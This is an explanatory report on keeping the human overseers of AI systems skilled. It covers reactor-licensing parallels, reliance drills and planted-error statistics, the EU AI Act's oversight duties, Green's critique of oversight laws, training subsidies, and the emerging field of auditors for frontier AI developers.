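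Tying the licence to one plant also weakens the training externality, which discourages firms from training people whom a rival might hire. An operator who leaves loses her licence, and her new employer must pay to qualify her for a different plant. She keeps her general knowledge, and the newer rules let the NRC waive the initial examination for someone with recent experience at a comparable plant. Even so, a competitor gains less by hiring away a reactor operator than by hiring away a trained lawyer.

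A regulator that helps maintain operators' skills needs experts of its own to approve examinations and recognise a poor simulator, and it can run short of them. The NRC is losing some of its experts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. One NRC commissioner told Congress in May 2026 that the most experienced people had left and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows".

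### Does any of this carry over to AI oversight?

Simulation may be easier for AI oversight than for aviation. A flight simulator has to imitate an aircraft's movement, sound and controls, whereas a lawyer reviewing an AI system's draft already works on a screen. Her firm could test her on old contracts with planted errors, much as the medical experiments did with scans and written cases. A long agent run would be harder to simulate. Experts would also have to write the answers, so the firm should build the tests while it still has those experts.

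Listing the skills to keep is much harder for AI systems than for reactors. A reactor has a limited number of systems, and engineers can work out in advance most of the ways they can fail. There is no comparable list of failures for an AI system that drafts contracts, answers tax questions and writes code. A firm could start with the most harmful errors and add new ones as reviewers find them, but Casner's results suggest that overseers who practise on a fixed set of errors may get good at finding only those. The tests would have to keep changing and include some unannounced errors.

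Regular testing could work for overseers even when their AI systems change quickly, if their domain expertise is tested separately from their knowledge of the system. Suppose a company gets a new version of its AI system every four months. An overseer who requalified every 24 months, like a reactor operator, would work with six versions between examinations, and what she had learned about the first version's typical mistakes might be useless by the end. But subjects such as contract law and anatomy change slowly, so the company could test her domain expertise without AI every year or two and give her a short test on the system's new failures with each version. This would not help if the new version took on work she had never learned to do.

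Overseers may also lose skills without anyone finding out. In aviation, crashes can reveal lost skills because aircraft carry recorders and independent investigators study the wreckage. But if a contract is missing a copyright clause, people may not notice for years, or ever. The Polish colonoscopy study was possible only because clinics already recorded how often doctors found growths. Most offices that use AI keep no such record, so they would have to test overseers regularly to detect a decline.

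Licensing every AI overseer the way reactor operators are licensed would also be too expensive to justify. A reactor has few operators, and an error by any of them could be extremely expensive, so years of simulator sessions are a modest part of the plant's budget. AI systems have far more overseers, and most of them check work where a mistake does limited damage. Regular requalification would make more sense for the few whose failure could kill people or go unnoticed at large scale, but even there, an employer competing on price has little reason to introduce it before its competitors do.

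Nuclear regulation also sets conditions under which a plant can rely less on operators' skill. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53*, a defence of the newer rules by a group that supports nuclear power, argues that operator requirements designed for large plants can become a main source of cost for smaller, more autonomous reactors. The NRC allows lighter requirements if the plant's design meets the conditions in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*. The plant must meet its safety criteria without relying on human action in an accident. No credible human error may be able to disable its safety features, and no equipment failure may credibly require someone to take over by hand.

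An employer that wanted to stop maintaining its overseers' skills could face the same test and have to show that results stay acceptable even when the overseer misses every error. It could show this for a system that sorts holiday photographs. For a system that drafts contracts or reads scans, it would need to know how often the system makes serious mistakes that no other safeguard catches, and employers now usually rely on the overseers to find that out.

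## What can employers and tool makers do to keep overseers skilled?

Most employers of AI overseers have no equivalent of the NRC to make them keep their staff in practice, so whether overseers stay skilled depends largely on employers and the companies that make the AI tools. Mitchell and colleagues listed measures that both could take. They marked their own ideas and cited earlier work for the rest, but some of that work recommends a measure without testing it. Many of the measures, such as enforced breaks, protect a reviewer's attention during the day and probably do little for her skill over the years. The table covers the measures most relevant to skill, or to finding out whether reviewers still use it.

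| Measure | Mainly for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Learners | An experiment found less over-reliance on AI but did not test lasting skill |
| Rotating between automated and unaided work | Experienced staff | An experiment found better monitoring later the same day |
| Regular work without AI | Experienced staff | Recommended, but no trial |
| Planting known errors | Experienced staff | Long used in airport security, better established as a test than as training |
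| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more evidence when more is at stake | Experienced staff | The inventory's own proposal, untested |
| Tracking whether an agent's output gets easier to skim as its reviewer tires | Experienced staff | The inventory's own proposal, untested |

### Letting learners try first

A tool can require people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this design and two similar ones, one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion and one that made them click to see it. Their 199 participants decided which ingredients to replace to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Together, the three designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Some over-reliance remained, as it did among the dermatology physicians, who all answered first but still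 gave up some right answers.

The experiment measured how people used advice that day, not whether they got better at the task. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people remember material better after trying to recall it than after rereading it, which is a separate reason to expect some learning. But a learner who types a careless guess just to see the AI's answer gets little practice.

A tool can also give less than a full solution. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they could not do before. They combined the answers with older research on teaching into a "playbook" for developers and tool makers. They recommend that AI do the incidental parts of a task and leave the learner the parts that build the skill she wants, and that it point out her errors but let her correct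 them. They have not tested the playbook, and they count only four survey responses in support of the second recommendation.

Suppose a junior programmer writes a function that crashes when a customer has no orders. An ordinary assistant rewrites the function. Under the playbook, the assistant would tell her which case fails, and she would work out why. That is good practice at fixing errors, but an overseer's job is mostly to find them, and here the assistant has already found the error for her. Choudhuri and colleagues list this as a pitfall. If she will later review AI-written code, the assistant should first tell her only that the function contains a fault, or let her search before it says anything.

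A tool that gives everyone explanations may help less than hoped, because the Trio programmers who did well with explanations had chosen to ask for them.

### Assigning work for what it teaches

Employers usually give a task to whoever can do it fastest, and for simple tasks that is now often an AI system. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose that the software dividing work between people and AI agents should also consider what a person would learn from each task. In what they call "curriculum-aware task routing", the software tracks each junior's progress and sends her tasks slightly beyond her current ability. An AI agent may do part of the work with her or give her a template, but it withdraws this help as she improves. They prefer this to having juniors watch an agent work, which they consider too passive.

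The agent might at first give a trainee lawyer a contract's structure and leave her to draft the clauses, then later give her only a summary of the deal, and finally nothing. Each step should depend on what she can do without the agent. The puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues showed that performance with help overstates what people can do alone, so software that tracked only her assisted work would withdraw the help too early.

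This system is only a proposal. It depends on identifying which tasks teach people skills, and researchers have hardly begun to do that. Companies that charge for AI by usage also lose revenue when the AI does less, so employers may have to ask for this feature.

Some employers are making changes without special software. In *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development*, Venables (2026) describes two professional services firms he came across the year before. Both were automating the routine work their juniors had learned from. One saw this as an almost existential long-term risk and was introducing new forms of apprenticeship alongside juniors' use of AI. The other knew of the problem but was doing little about it. Venables thinks the second firm may run short of skilled people in three to five years. He does not name the firms, and it is too early for results.

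### Unaided work for experienced staff

Experienced staff already have the skill, so employers need to give them occasions to use it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Tomašev and colleagues would have the software deliberately send people some tasks that an AI agent could do more efficiently. They also suggest asking experts to explain their judgments in writing, or to list in advance how a plan might fail, so that the experts don't just click "approve".

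Rotating overseers through manual work has the best experimental support, from a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy. Participants did several flight-simulation tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught few of the system's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some of them then took over the engine task for 10 minutes, and after handing it back they caught significantly more failures than participants who had never taken over. This shows that a short spell of manual work can restore attention, but not that an afternoon of unaided drafting each month would preserve a lawyer's judgment for ten years.

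Employers may need to start protecting overseers' skills before they see a problem. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues of clinicians who used an AI system to plan treatment. Early gains in efficiency hid a gradual dulling of the clinicians' judgment, which the researchers called "intuition rust".

A few software teams report trying something similar:

- The website No AI Fridays asks teams to write code by hand one day a week. Its author, who describes himself as the CEO of the web programming tool htmx, says that he has made this compulsory there. The site is partly tongue-in-cheek and gives no results. It does allow automated tools that comment on handwritten code, because the programmer can learn from their comments.
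- Anthropic's Claude Code team started holding hackathons and lunches at which staff program in pairs. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees' work a 'lonely experience'*, the purpose was to relieve loneliness. The team's leader called both successful and said that she learned something every time she watched a colleague work. But the company says that pairing is now increasingly about seeing how a colleague uses AI tools, which teaches a different skill from finding a fault by hand.

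IT Brew's *How to prevent skill atrophy in the age of AI-assisted coding* reports a 2026 survey of 30,903 developers in which 59 percent said they intentionally avoid AI at work or school. Fear of losing job skills was one of the main reasons, at 17 percent. Ed Frederici, the chief technology officer of the software company Appfire, recommends in the article an "oral defense", in which a developer explains why she accepted the AI's code. This slows work much less than a day without AI and would quickly expose someone who had not read the code. It exercises her ability to explain code more than her ability to write it, but a reviewer may need to explain code more often.

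### How a reliance drill would run

Employers also need to check that practice works by testing whether their overseers still catch errors. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a test in which an organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse and observes whether people follow it. They define over-reliance as trying to follow AI advice on a problem one would have solved better alone.

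Their main example is a hypothetical group of doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients' emails. The drill has five steps:

1. The organisers choose the kind of error. Accuracy matters more than speed here, so they use small mistakes that could harm a patient's health.
2. They assess the risk. They set up the email system so that it can't send a message during a drill, and they let doctors suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent reply.
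3. In about one email in 1,000, they instruct the AI system to include a mistake. A doctor who reports it passes, and one who tries to send the email fails.
4. They check for harm to patients or staff and explain the drill to the doctor, so that she doesn't start rejecting good advice.
5. They respond to failures in proportion. A doctor who fails once gets a warning, and one who keeps failing might take a course. If many doctors fail, the organisation might add safeguards or, in the extreme, stop using the AI system.

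Where even a brief error would be too dangerous, as in the command of nuclear weapons, Hunter and colleagues propose holding drills only in a separate training environment.

The doctor might fail a drill because she read the email carelessly or because she no longer knows enough medicine to see the mistake. To find out which, an organiser could show her the email again and tell her it contains an error. If she now finds it, she needs a lighter workload or a break more than retraining.

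Hunter and colleagues outline a trial of reliance drills with about 150 medical students, in which one group would get one or two drills with feedback while answering questions with AI help. They have not run a drill at work. The closest evidence comes from companies that send their own staff fake scam emails. In a study published in 2022, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Employees who fell for a fake email saw a training page, but this did not make them harder to fool and may have had the opposite effect. Reliance drills might likewise be more useful for measuring overreliance on AI than for correcting it.

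Planted errors may still help by making errors less rare. Airports have inserted images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage for decades, and the software tells screeners whether they caught each one. In a 2005 laboratory study of a similar task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If code reviewers behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of errors as AI improves and errors become rarer. Planted errors could partly counteract this. Planting an error in one email in 1,000 is probably too infrequent to have that effect, since a doctor who sends 50 AI-drafted emails a day would see one only about once a month.

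### Twenty planted errors a quarter

Mitchell and colleagues call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. The strength of the response that is justified depends on how many errors the employer plants.

Suppose five programmers review code written by an AI agent, and their manager plants 20 errors in it each quarter. The reviewers know she does this but not where the errors are, and she removes any they miss before the code goes live. This quarter they catch 12.

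The manager estimates that the team catches 60 percent of such errors, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 81 percent. She can't tell whether the team misses most of them or only a fifth.

The result also gives her a rough estimate of how many real errors the team missed. If the team found 90 real errors in the quarter and catches 60 percent, there were about 150 (90 ÷ 0.6), so 60 remain. Across the confidence interval, the number remaining ranges from about 21 to 160. Software engineers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. It assumes planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. But the manager can plant only errors she can think of, so the agent's own errors may well be harder to find, and more of them may remain than she calculates.

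Now suppose the team caught 16 of 20 in the previous quarter. The fall from 80 to 60 percent could be due to chance. If the team's true rate had been 70 percent in both quarters, it would still catch at least four fewer errors in the second quarter about one time in nine. The two results are compatible with anything from a true improvement of 8 percentage points to a true decline of 44. She would need about 80 planted errors in each period to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real fall from 80 to 60 percent, which at 20 a quarter means comparing one year with another.

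A fall from 16 to 12 therefore justifies inexpensive steps. The manager should check whether this quarter's errors were harder or the reviewers were busier. She can return the eight missed errors to the reviewers and tell them that each piece of code contains a fault, as in the email drill. She can also plant more errors next quarter. Retraining the whole team would be premature. If the team had caught 16 errors in each of four earlier quarters and then 12 in each of the next two, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 or 3 percent of the time. That would give her good reason to reduce the amount of code each person reviews or to pay for regular practice.

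Some misses need action regardless of the total. If one of the eight would have let customers read each other's invoices, the manager should immediately require a second reviewer for any change to who can see which data.

She should not use the results to rank her staff, because each reviewer saw only about four planted errors. Someone who catches 70 percent of errors in the long run will miss at least two out of four about a third of the time.

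### What these measures cost

Practicing without AI reduces output, and the loss grows as AI gets better. If AI makes a programmer 25 percent more productive, working without it one day a week reduces her weekly output by 4 percent. If AI doubles her productivity, the reduction is 10 percent. *No AI Fridays* argues that a firm with such large gains can easily spare a day. The firm would still produce 80 percent more than it did before AI, though it would give up more output than a firm that gained little.

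Practicing without AI may hurt employees' standing at work. Sims reports in *Forced to vibe code at work, programmers say their skills are deteriorating* that some employers require programmers to use AI or count its use in performance reviews. Such rules have led some Amazon employees to exaggerate how much they use AI. Under these rules, a programmer who spends Friday writing code by hand looks less productive and less cooperative, even if the practice will make her a better reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing output targets that discourage careful checking.

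Testing overseers also involves monitoring them. Some measures in the inventory track how long people take over each review and how often they disagree with the AI. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse these data to judge performance, and that people may aim for the measure and neglect its purpose. A reviewer who earns a bonus for catching planted errors will learn which kinds of errors her manager tends to plant. Reporting only team totals would reduce this problem, but it would also hide which individuals need help. Hunter and colleagues add that drills could make staff anxious or lead them to use AI tools that their employer does not monitor.

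Many users dislike being slowed down. In the experiment on replacing ingredients, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that sells such a tool may lose customers to one whose tool just gives answers. To limit approval fatigue, Tomašev and colleagues would add checks only where a mistake would be serious or the AI system is uncertain. That protects reviewers' attention but gives them less practice on routine cases, from which they learn what normal work looks like.

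Finally, competitors can skip these measures and poach people a more careful firm has trained, though Venables notes that not every firm can do this. Poaching reduces the value of planted errors least, because they can reveal weak reviewing within a year or so, while most of the reviewers still work at the firm. Giving a junior work that an AI agent could do faster benefits the firm only after several years, and by then she may be reviewing contracts for another firm.

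## What do laws require of the people who oversee AI, and who pays for their training?

An employer who pays for staff to practice without AI can lose business to one who doesn't, unless a law makes both pay. Three articles of the European Union's AI Act bear on overseers' skills. They require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and to assign that oversight to competent people, but they don't specify how to test that competence or when to recheck it.

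### Three articles of the AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes an AI system's provider, which develops it or sells it under its own name, from its deployer, which uses it at work. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine.

| Article | Who has the duty | Which systems | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | All | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy |
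| 14 | Providers | High-risk | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Deployers | High-risk | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

The current wording of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely.

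This is a duty to design the system well. A company that sells head-scan software can explain where the software performs poorly and let the radiologist reject its findings, but it can't teach her to recognise a bleed.

The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses her own ability by requiring the hospital to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The hospital must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people, and must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Otherwise, the hospital is free to organise its staff and resources.

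The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Even for these systems, the article doesn't specify how either person should prove their competence.

### Who counts as competent?

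The German technology association VDE reads "competence" in Article 26 of the EU AI Act as a reference to AI literacy under Article 4. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. On this reading, a hospital could meet the competence requirement with a course on how AI fails, even if the people who took it could not read a scan.

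The text of Article 26 supports a broader reading than AI literacy alone. It requires the competence "necessary" for overseeing the particular system, and it doesn't mention Article 4, the Act's AI literacy provision. The Act's preamble describes AI literacy as only part of an overseer's competence. Article 14 also requires that overseers can interpret the system's output correctly, which for a head scan requires knowing anatomy. A court would probably expect some domain expertise, but it would have to decide how much.

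The Act also doesn't specify how long competence lasts. Suppose the hospital appoints a radiologist with 15 years' experience in 2028. By 2038 she may have spent ten years reading scans that AI has already marked, and no article requires the hospital to test her without it. The hospital must use people who currently have the necessary competence, so it could be in breach if she has lost hers, but someone would first have to find that out. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, criticises Articles 4 and 14 for largely assuming a stable relationship between what people can do and what machines can do. It proposes making structured practice without AI an institutional requirement.

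*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that company teams asked to document their oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who has the authority to override the system, but not whether that person would know when to do it.

### Checking whether oversight works

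*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An assessor could turn the article into a checklist, with items such as the skills an overseer needs or the longest time an overseer may work without a break. Such a list is easy to use, but it could keep growing indefinitely, and a company could meet every item and still have overseers who miss errors. The company could instead measure whether its overseers actually prevent harm, which is closer to the article's purpose but much harder.

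Measuring how well teams catch errors would take far more data than most companies collect. If a regulator required teams to catch 70 percent of serious errors and tested each team with 20 planted ones, a team that catches only 60 percent would pass a quarter of the time, and one that catches 80 percent would fail about 9 percent of the time. The regulator would also have to justify the 70 percent threshold. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of people's roles in running AI systems, points out that there is no agreed standard of "safe enough" from which to derive one.

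*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that Article 14 requires a person to be able to override the system, but that a regulator can verify that ability no better than the company's clients can. It therefore proposes relying on promises to pay when things go wrong, which would be expensive for a company with weak overseers to make. This approach depends on how large a penalty courts will enforce, and it works poorly for errors that nobody discovers, such as the missing copyright clause.

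More detailed rules may come from technical standards. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published its non-binding guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline* (2025). The guide lists "forced error" among its measures for keeping overseers aware, which appears close to the reliance drills proposed by Hunter and colleagues. If the final standard included regular drills, companies would have a reason to run them that doesn't depend on their competitors choosing to do the same.

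### What the Omnibus changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties and softened the literacy duty. It did not change the wording of Article 26's competence requirement. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Software that reads scans is usually a medical device, so the later date will generally apply to it.

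The literacy duty changed more. Companies previously had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy", according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's comparison of the two texts, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy and, according to the firm, need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, calls this an "obligation of means" rather than a purely voluntary scheme in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that does nothing still breaks the law, but one that offers a reasonable course probably complies even if its staff learn little.

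The legislators gave their reasons in the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. They had heard that a strict duty would not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular. That objection is fair for a rule that covers every business with a chatbot. But if VDE's reading of Article 26 prevailed, the competence of people overseeing high-risk systems would depend on a duty that no longer requires any particular level of knowledge.

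Of the three duties, only the softened one applies to many of the overseers described so far. A private law firm that drafts contracts with AI, or a company that uses an agent to write its payment software, is generally not using a high-risk system. AI has also taken over much of the work that used to train juniors in both law and software.

### Ben Green's case against oversight laws

Laws that rely on human overseers may do harm even if well drafted. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee these algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement.

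Green argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight that any of these policies call for. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to evade, because an agency can have an employee approve whatever the machine recommends. Giving people real discretion doesn't solve the problem, since they often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges regularly departed from algorithms' advice on whether to release defendants before trial, but often to detain people the algorithm recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

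Under the policies that called for meaningful oversight, overseers were supposed to understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. Green cites experiments in which explanations did not help people use predictions better and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Like Bainbridge, he also objects that overseers have to check a machine that was chosen because it does the job better than they do.

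Green's second objection is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that the score is useful only if it is allowed to change sentences, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

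Overseers can also be blamed for other people's decisions. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. The investigators should have checked more carefully, but the department's leaders chose the system.

If Green is right, better training for overseers is not always an improvement. He argues that more effective oversight would make it harder to oppose a system that should not exist, such as one that violates people's rights even when it is accurate.

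### Replies to Green, and his own alternative

Green's evidence is strongest for the kind of decision he studied. A judge can't know at a hearing whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, and if she detains him, she never finds out whether he would have been. A radiologist, by contrast, can often learn from a biopsy whether she was right, and the mammogram experiment suggests that experience helps radiologists resist wrong advice. Green also mentions an exception in his own field, where child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

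He also defines human oversight more narrowly than the AI Act does, as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction. This definition excludes the clinical safety officer who notices months later that the software has become less accurate. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as one layer in a larger risk management system and say it cannot address every risk. They add that it needs enough time, resources and clear responsibilities, which the individual overseer usually doesn't control.

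Later work finds Article 14 an improvement on the policies Green criticised most. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* compares it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by machine. A clerk who signs every loan refusal takes part in each decision but may not be overseeing anything, while a supervisor who looks for patterns across thousands of refusals, and can stop the system, may protect applicants better without signing any. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, so an employer can't comply just by adding a signature. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* defends oversight where its four conditions hold, but warns against writing "effective oversight" into law without defining it and suggests that the Act would benefit from such conditions.

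Green does not want to abolish human oversight. He proposes "institutional oversight", in which a government agency has to justify an algorithm before using it:

- The agency first asks whether an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses should be banned, and the more a decision depends on individual circumstances, the smaller the algorithm's part in it should be.
- If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency has to show by experiment that they can, preferably first with laypeople and then with the staff who will do the job. It also plans how to monitor them afterwards.
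- The public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and has to approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council has to approve surveillance technology.

Article 14 does not require a comparable experiment. Green's proposal would supply the evidence of competence that the Act lacks, but an experiment before adoption tests people who learned the job without the algorithm. Like Bainbridge's former manual operators, they are likely to be the best overseers the system will ever have. The agency would have to repeat the experiment every few years with newly trained staff to learn whether the approval was still justified.

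### Professions that tie a licence to practice

Professional regulators set their own rules on competence, which also cover people whose AI systems are not high-risk. Some require a minimum amount of practice. In the United States, a doctor who interprets mammograms must have read at least 960 examinations in the previous 24 months, or about 40 a month. A doctor who falls short must read more under direct supervision before working alone again. Reactor operators who have missed shifts face a similar rule.

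Such a minimum prevents disuse only if doctors do the skilled part of each case themselves. An examination counts towards the 960 even if AI has already marked the suspicious areas, so a doctor could meet the requirement every year while doing less and less of the searching. Readers in Britain's breast screening programme are expected to read 5,000 cases a year, and they also take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, in which they judge sets of 60 challenging cases whose true outcomes the organisers know. If they take these tests without AI, a fall in their scores could reveal a loss of skill that a count of cases would not show.

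EU law requires statutory auditors to complete at least three years of practical training before they qualify, two thirds of it with an approved auditor or audit firm. This guarantees that trainees work near people with the expertise, but not that they learn it, because a trainee could meet the requirement by spending three years passing on an AI system's results instead of testing accounts. Regulators have begun to look at the tools too. In June 2025, Britain's Financial Reporting Council reported that the six largest audit firms did not formally measure how automated tools affected the quality of their audits. Firms that don't measure this are unlikely to know how the tools affect their trainees.

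Continuing education rules for lawyers are mostly based on hours of study. California requires 25 hours every three years, and a lawyer can meet most of that by attending lectures. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales dropped its requirement of 16 hours a year in 2016 and now expects solicitors to identify and fill the gaps in their own knowledge. That suits people who can recognize their gaps, unlike the accountants who had forgotten how to handle fixed assets.

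Guidance on AI for lawyers has focused on how they use it. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI says that lawyers must understand the tools' limits, check the output as carefully as the task demands, and supervise how their staff use them. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered two cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. One of the lawyers was very junior, and the court asked her regulator to look into how she had been supervised and whether she was competent to do the work her seniors gave her. The threat of such an inquiry gives supervisors a reason to read juniors' drafts closely, which also helps the juniors learn.

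### Public money for trainees

In the example based on Garicano's argument, a law firm could lose $110,000 on a junior lawyer if AI takes over the contract review that used to pay for her training. Governments already cover part of such costs in some professions, most generously in medicine. The US government spent about $14.5 billion on training doctors after medical school in 2015, according to the Government Accountability Office, most of it through Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. A hospital receives this money whether or not AI could do junior doctors' work more cheaply, which protects them from the market forces that affect junior programmers. But the payments depend mainly on how many trainees a hospital has, and in 2018 the Office found that the government lacked the information to evaluate what it was getting for its money.

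England pays for apprenticeships through a levy. Since 2017, employers have paid 0.5 percent of their wage bill above £3 million, so one with a wage bill of £10 million pays £35,000 a year. They can spend the money only on approved training and assessment. In principle, a levy addresses the training externality well, because firms that poach trained staff pay it too. But the results were disappointing at first. Apprenticeship starts in England fell from about 495,000 in the year before most of the new rules applied to about 376,000 in the year after.

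The levy has also become less useful to the professions that supply overseers. In January 2026 the government stopped funding most new master's-level apprenticeships for people aged 22 and over, to leave more money for younger people and lower-level training. School leavers can still get funding, but many graduates are too old to qualify. The master's-level apprenticeships include those for solicitors and qualified accountants, which had funding limits of £27,000 and £21,000.

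From 2020 France paid employers up to €8,000 for an apprentice's first year. The government later cut this to €6,000, and in 2025 to €5,000 for firms with fewer than 250 employees and €2,000 for most larger ones. New apprenticeships more than doubled between 2019 and 2023, with much of the growth among students in higher education. The national audit office, the Cour des comptes, argued in 2022 that apprenticeships did most to help people with few qualifications find work and that the subsidies should favour them.

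That makes sense if the aim is to reduce youth unemployment. A subsidy for a graduate who would have found a job anyway does little to reduce it, even if more training would have made her a better auditor. Both countries have judged their schemes mainly by who gets trained and who finds work, so neither has much evidence on whether apprentices can later catch mistakes in the work of other people or AI systems.

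The French subsidy is also small compared with a loss of $110,000, and an employer receives it whatever the apprentice does. England's levy is better targeted at learning, but a firm can't use it to pay an apprentice's wages or to replace the fees a senior lawyer gives up when she spends an afternoon going through a draft with the apprentice. That time is the expensive part of teaching tacit knowledge, and of these three schemes only the American payments to teaching hospitals contribute substantially to such costs.

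## Where do the auditors of frontier AI developers come from?

Nobody has settled what trainee auditors of frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) should learn, whereas governments that subsidise training for surgeons or solicitors know roughly what it should cover. Even so, two American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and the largest developers promised to let outsiders examine their work.

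### What the laws and pledges ask for

| Text | What it requires or promises | When | What the auditor must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of each large frontier developer | From 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | From 2029 | The team must together have the skills the audit needs |
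| White House accord | Six companies will use an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed September 2026 | Not specified |
| Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside evaluators will work inside the company | From autumn 2026 | Not specified, and the company chooses the evaluators |

Illinois auditors check whether a developer has met its obligations under the act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside reviewers, the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. Illinois auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for auditing company accounts, but AI has no nationally recognised ones, so it is unclear what auditors will have to do in 2028 to comply.

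California's registry of auditors will work more like a directory than a licence. Under *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), an auditor supplies a description of up to 500 words, the standards it applies and any certifications it holds. The state publishes this with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The act requires no examination or minimum experience, but the agency that runs the registry may add competence standards later.

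Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. None of these texts says how to test an auditor's competence, just as the EU AI Act's rule on overseers doesn't say how to test theirs.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by admitting "embedded evaluators". In October 2026 Anthropic gave office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for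 four months, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

### A small field

METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If each of the accord's six companies wanted a METR team as large as Anthropic's, METR would have to send 36 people and could hardly keep up its own research.

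Funding for AI auditors is growing quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, which tests how well models do the work of particular industries, grew from 8 employees to about 30 during 2026. These organisations can now offer more jobs, but they are recruiting from a small pool of people who have examined a frontier developer before.

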